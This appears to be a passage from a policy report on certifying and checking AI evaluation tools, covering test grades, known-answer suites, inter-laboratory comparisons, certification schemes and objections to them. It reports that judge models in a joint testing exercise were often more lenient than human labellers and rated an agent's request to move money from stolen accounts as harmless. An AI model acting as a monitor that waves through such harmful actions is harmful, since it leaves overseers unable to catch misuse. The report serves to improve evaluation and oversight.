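| Access control | Recommended | Named people who may see secret items or edit results | Also separate roles, which an inspector tests by trying forbidden actions |
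| Protection against alteration and loss | Recommended | Log's hash held by an outsider, and a backup | Also a second record of the model calls, and a successful trial of the backup |

The evaluator has to fix the grade before the run, like the label on a log, so that nobody can downgrade a disappointing result afterwards. A good result can also be treated as if it had a higher grade, such as when a score from a daily test ends up in a press release. A standard could require the tool to print the grade beside every score, and require a new run at the medium grade before publication. Checking the old run more thoroughly would not be enough, because the developer may have picked it from many.

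### The maker, the user and the outside tester

The cheapest check is the maker's own declaration that the tool meets the standard. The maker can renew it with every release, and it is enough for the basic grade. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), an early draft of the planned ISO/IEC 42007, includes both these declarations and certificates from independent bodies. But a maker can unknowingly declare a faulty tool correct, since most of the scoring bugs described earlier surprised the people who wrote the code.

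A qualification kit adds tests that users run in their own set-up, so it can reveal a changed prompt template or an incompatible software package. Its weakness is that the same people usually write the tool and the expected results. If the developers who wrote LM Eval's BBQ code had also written a kit, they might well have put the "unknown" answers in the usual positions again, and the tests would have passed.

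Independent test suites avoid this, and NIST has long used them for other software. In its programme for cryptographic algorithms, a server generates inputs such as keys and messages, the developer's program computes the outputs, and the server compares them with the correct ones. The server generates new inputs for each test, so a developer can't pass by storing the answers. The developer has to go through an accredited laboratory. NIST then publicly lists the validated version and the computer environment in which it passed.

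A NIST project tests forensic software that investigators use to copy disks or recover deleted files, for example by having a tool copy a disk whose contents are already known. NIST describes what each tool got wrong rather than certifying the tools, and the Department of Homeland Security publishes the reports. Laboratories can also run some of the tests themselves and share the results.

Both methods could work for AI evaluation. A public body could keep a large set of stored replies with agreed marks, send each tool a fresh selection of right and wrong replies, and compare the tool's item marks and final score with the agreed ones. A pass-or-fail result would suit the code that counts marks and handles missing replies. For tools that score free text, an error report would be more useful, because buyers could see whether the errors matter for a particular test.

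Even a good test suite covers only the cases its designers thought of. Nicky Mouha and Christopher Celi reported in 2020 that Apple's validated cryptographic library went into an infinite loop on inputs of about four gigabytes or more. The fault affected 11 of the library's 12 hash functions. NIST's tests had missed it because their longest input was about eight kilobytes.

### Several laboratories, one system

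Chemical and medical laboratories regularly test the same sample and compare their results. For AI evaluation, such a comparison would work best in two rounds. Every laboratory would first score the same stored replies, then query the same system independently.

Suppose five laboratories run the 500-item test from the earlier examples and report 60.4%, 59.6%, 60.8%, 59.2% and 55.0%. The first four agree within the 2.8 points that chance could explain, but the last is 4.2 points below the next lowest. If the fifth laboratory marked the stored replies correctly in the first round, its scorer is probably fine, and the laboratory should look for a fault in its prompts, settings or model provider.

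The closest thing to this in AI is a series of joint exercises by the International Network's members. Singapore, Japan and the UK led one of the earlier exercises, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* introduces the third, on agents, which had nine participants.

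*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports its results in two parts. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran all the main tests with Moonshot. Two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two other models judged the agents' actions, and people from the participating institutes then labelled the same runs.

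The judge models disagreed with the people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. In one task, the agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. The team also had to rewrite the judges' instructions, because the first version listed only ways to fail and could lead the judges to flag successful outcomes as failures.

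These results are good evidence that judge models need checking, but they are little help in judging whether laboratories agree. Most institutes labelled only their own languages, so an apparent difference between Farsi and French may be due to different annotators. English was an exception because Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's labels.

Some annotators also readily marked difficult cases as "not applicable", while others insisted on a pass or fail. This choice could change the pass rate, which was the number of passes divided by all tasks. If 20 of the 156 tasks were borderline, an annotator who passed half of them would report a rate 6.4 percentage points higher than one who marked all 20 as not applicable. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) have since run a joint evaluation to further study how agents handle sensitive data and why people and judge models differ.

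For the part on hacking, the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models on Cybench's 40 tasks and 79 simpler tasks from the Intercode benchmark. All three began with the same baseline settings and ten attempts per task, then each varied different settings. The main results compare settings and models rather than institutes, so they don't show how closely the three baselines agreed.

They do make it possible to estimate how closely the institutes should have agreed. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, one model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. Even if the model had a 50% chance of solving each of these tasks, two institutes that each ran ten attempts per task should get scores within about 3.7 points of each other 95% of the time. With a single attempt per task, the tolerance would be almost 12 points, which is too wide to reveal most faults.

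Agreement between the institutes would not have proved their scores right, because they used the same faulty test. Seah and colleagues found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task's instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Other laboratories using the same task would have reproduced that error. A comparison should therefore include at least one laboratory that uses a different tool and a separately checked copy of the tasks.

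Having many reviewers doesn't guarantee a correct report either. In the exercise's analysis, one model's success rate falls as the temperature setting rises, but the key findings attribute the fall to the other model.

### Who certifies whom in late 2026

Some of the institutions that could check evaluations already exist, but they mostly certify AI products, companies or people rather than the testing software.

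BSI launched three AI assurance schemes in October 2026, according to *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026). They cover high-risk biometric systems, the performance of language models and the management of product risks. In the language model scheme, BSI uses defined, measurable criteria to test a model that a company has adapted for its own use, according to BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*. In the product risk scheme, BSI uses NIST's risk framework and ISO/IEC 23894 to assess how well a company controls the risks of one product.

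The accreditation of an AI evaluator should list the kinds of test it covers, such as multiple-choice questions or agents in a sandbox. In March 2026, for example, the Dutch accreditation body gave BSI temporary accreditation to assess biometric systems under the EU's AI Act (BSI, 2026). That covers a narrow kind of product, and a laboratory accredited for face recognition has not shown that it can test a chatbot. An assessor could apply ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory standard, and ask the laboratory to run a known-answer suite during the visit.

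DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's technology ministry, compares three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance:

- Certifying or registering the people who do the work
- Certifying a process, such as a bias audit
- Accrediting the firms

DSIT chose to start with people because it considers the market too young to benefit fully from the other two. More than 524 companies in the UK offered AI assurance in 2024, but none of the existing certificates of competence came from a body accredited by the UK's national accreditation service. A year later, a consortium was working on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information assessors need, according to techUK's *One year on*. The National Physical Laboratory leads a new Centre for AI Measurement.

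Starting with people is reasonable for assurance in general, which includes legal and ethical judgement. It would help less with evaluation tools, because a well-qualified assessor who uses a faulty harness will still report the wrong score. The reasons for waiting to certify processes are also weaker for software. DSIT worries that certifying a process may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, but people already agree on how to check whether a program averages 500 marks correctly.

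ISO/IEC 42007 will give guidance to organisations that design certification schemes for AI systems. SC 42 is writing it with experts from ISO's conformity assessment committee, and the German comment period on the August 2026 draft ended on 3 November, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026). DAkkS, the German accreditation body, expects publication in late 2027.

The 2024 draft already allowed a scheme to have several levels of assessment, depending on the risk and the possible effect of a failure, so a scheme could include grades like the ones above. The drafters disagreed about how much a certificate for a company's management system should count. Some objected that a company sets its own objectives under such a system, which may fall short of what others expect. The same objection applies to evaluation, where a company could have excellent procedures for approving changes and still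 approve a scorer that accepts wrong answers.

Germany also has a lighter option for AI systems below the EU's high-risk threshold. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) describes a voluntary quality standard and an online testing portal for these systems. This is a precedent for relaxing requirements when the stakes are lower, although here the stakes are judged by the AI system's risk rather than by how a test result is used.

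### Cost, delay, false confidence and large firms

The most obvious objection to strict requirements is cost. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science expects that outside evaluators will often be short of resources, and considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice. The objection has less force for ordinary scoring code, because known-answer tests on a dummy system cost very little.

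Judge models take more work to check. If a person needs three minutes to label an answer, the roughly 200 labels in the example from Lee and colleagues take ten hours. An evaluator that tests ten systems needs 100 hours, unless it can show that the judge makes the same errors on all of them. This is a good reason not to require fresh labels at the basic grade, but it doesn't justify publishing a leaderboard when the judge's error rates are unknown.

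Volunteers who maintain a free tool earn nothing from the decisions that others base on its scores, and they might stop maintaining it if a standard made them responsible for qualification. The usual reply is to put the duty on whoever relies on the score, as aviation and car standards do. The analogy is imperfect, because an aircraft maker pays its tool suppliers and can ask them for documents. Public money for a shared test suite would help. DSIT set aside £11 million for new assurance methods, but its fund is aimed at the risks of highly capable AI, so it may not pay for maintaining ordinary scoring code.

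Delay could make a certificate useless. Certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, took six months to a year on average, according to a 2021 survey cited by DSIT. A tool with weekly releases would be at least 26 versions past the certified one by the time its certificate arrived. In 2024, the drafters of ISO/IEC 42007 wrote "Not sure how to tackle this" beside the question of when a software fix should trigger a new assessment.

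The best way to limit the delay from outside assessment is probably to have an outsider approve the test suite and the maker's procedure for changes, then let the maker run the suite automatically at every release. As with measuring instruments, changes that can't affect the score would be exempt. Both sides of this argument rely on analogies, since the figures for the delay come from security products and the remedy comes from aviation, measuring instruments and cryptography. Nobody has yet shown how long it would take to assess an AI evaluation tool.

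The evidence for **false confidence** is stronger. Apple's library was validated and still had the fault. DSIT also cites a World Privacy Forum report that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm, although these tools do much more than score answers. In National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst ‘wild west’ of unchecked providers*, BSI's digital director warns that the quality of AI audits could vary radically. His remedy is ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the certifiers. BSI stands to benefit from that conclusion because it sells both standards and certificates, but the concern is reasonable.

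A certificate would mislead less if it named the exact version, the metrics and the judge model, and came with the full list of errors, as in NIST's forensic reports. It should also lapse when any of the named parts changes. The case for this again rests mostly on analogy. There is no evidence yet that people who look up an AI score would read such a list, and many will probably see only the word "certified", so the label should be narrow, for example "scoring code passed the known-answer suite" instead of "certified evaluation".

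Large firms can pay for certificates more easily than small ones, and may welcome rules that keep competitors out. According to DSIT, many firms in the survey avoided security certification because of its cost. BSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* states that BSI does not both advise and certify the same client where interests could conflict. This rule protects BSI's impartiality, but a small company that needs both services may have to pay two suppliers.

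Tiedrich (2026), in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, argues the opposite, that better evaluation could lower the cost of running AI and widen competition, but this is a prediction about evaluation as a whole. The joint exercise offers some direct evidence that sharing tools lets smaller organisations take part. Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks, and Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks and joined the analysis without having to run the whole test itself. But these were public institutes that wanted to cooperate, and competing companies may be less willing to share.
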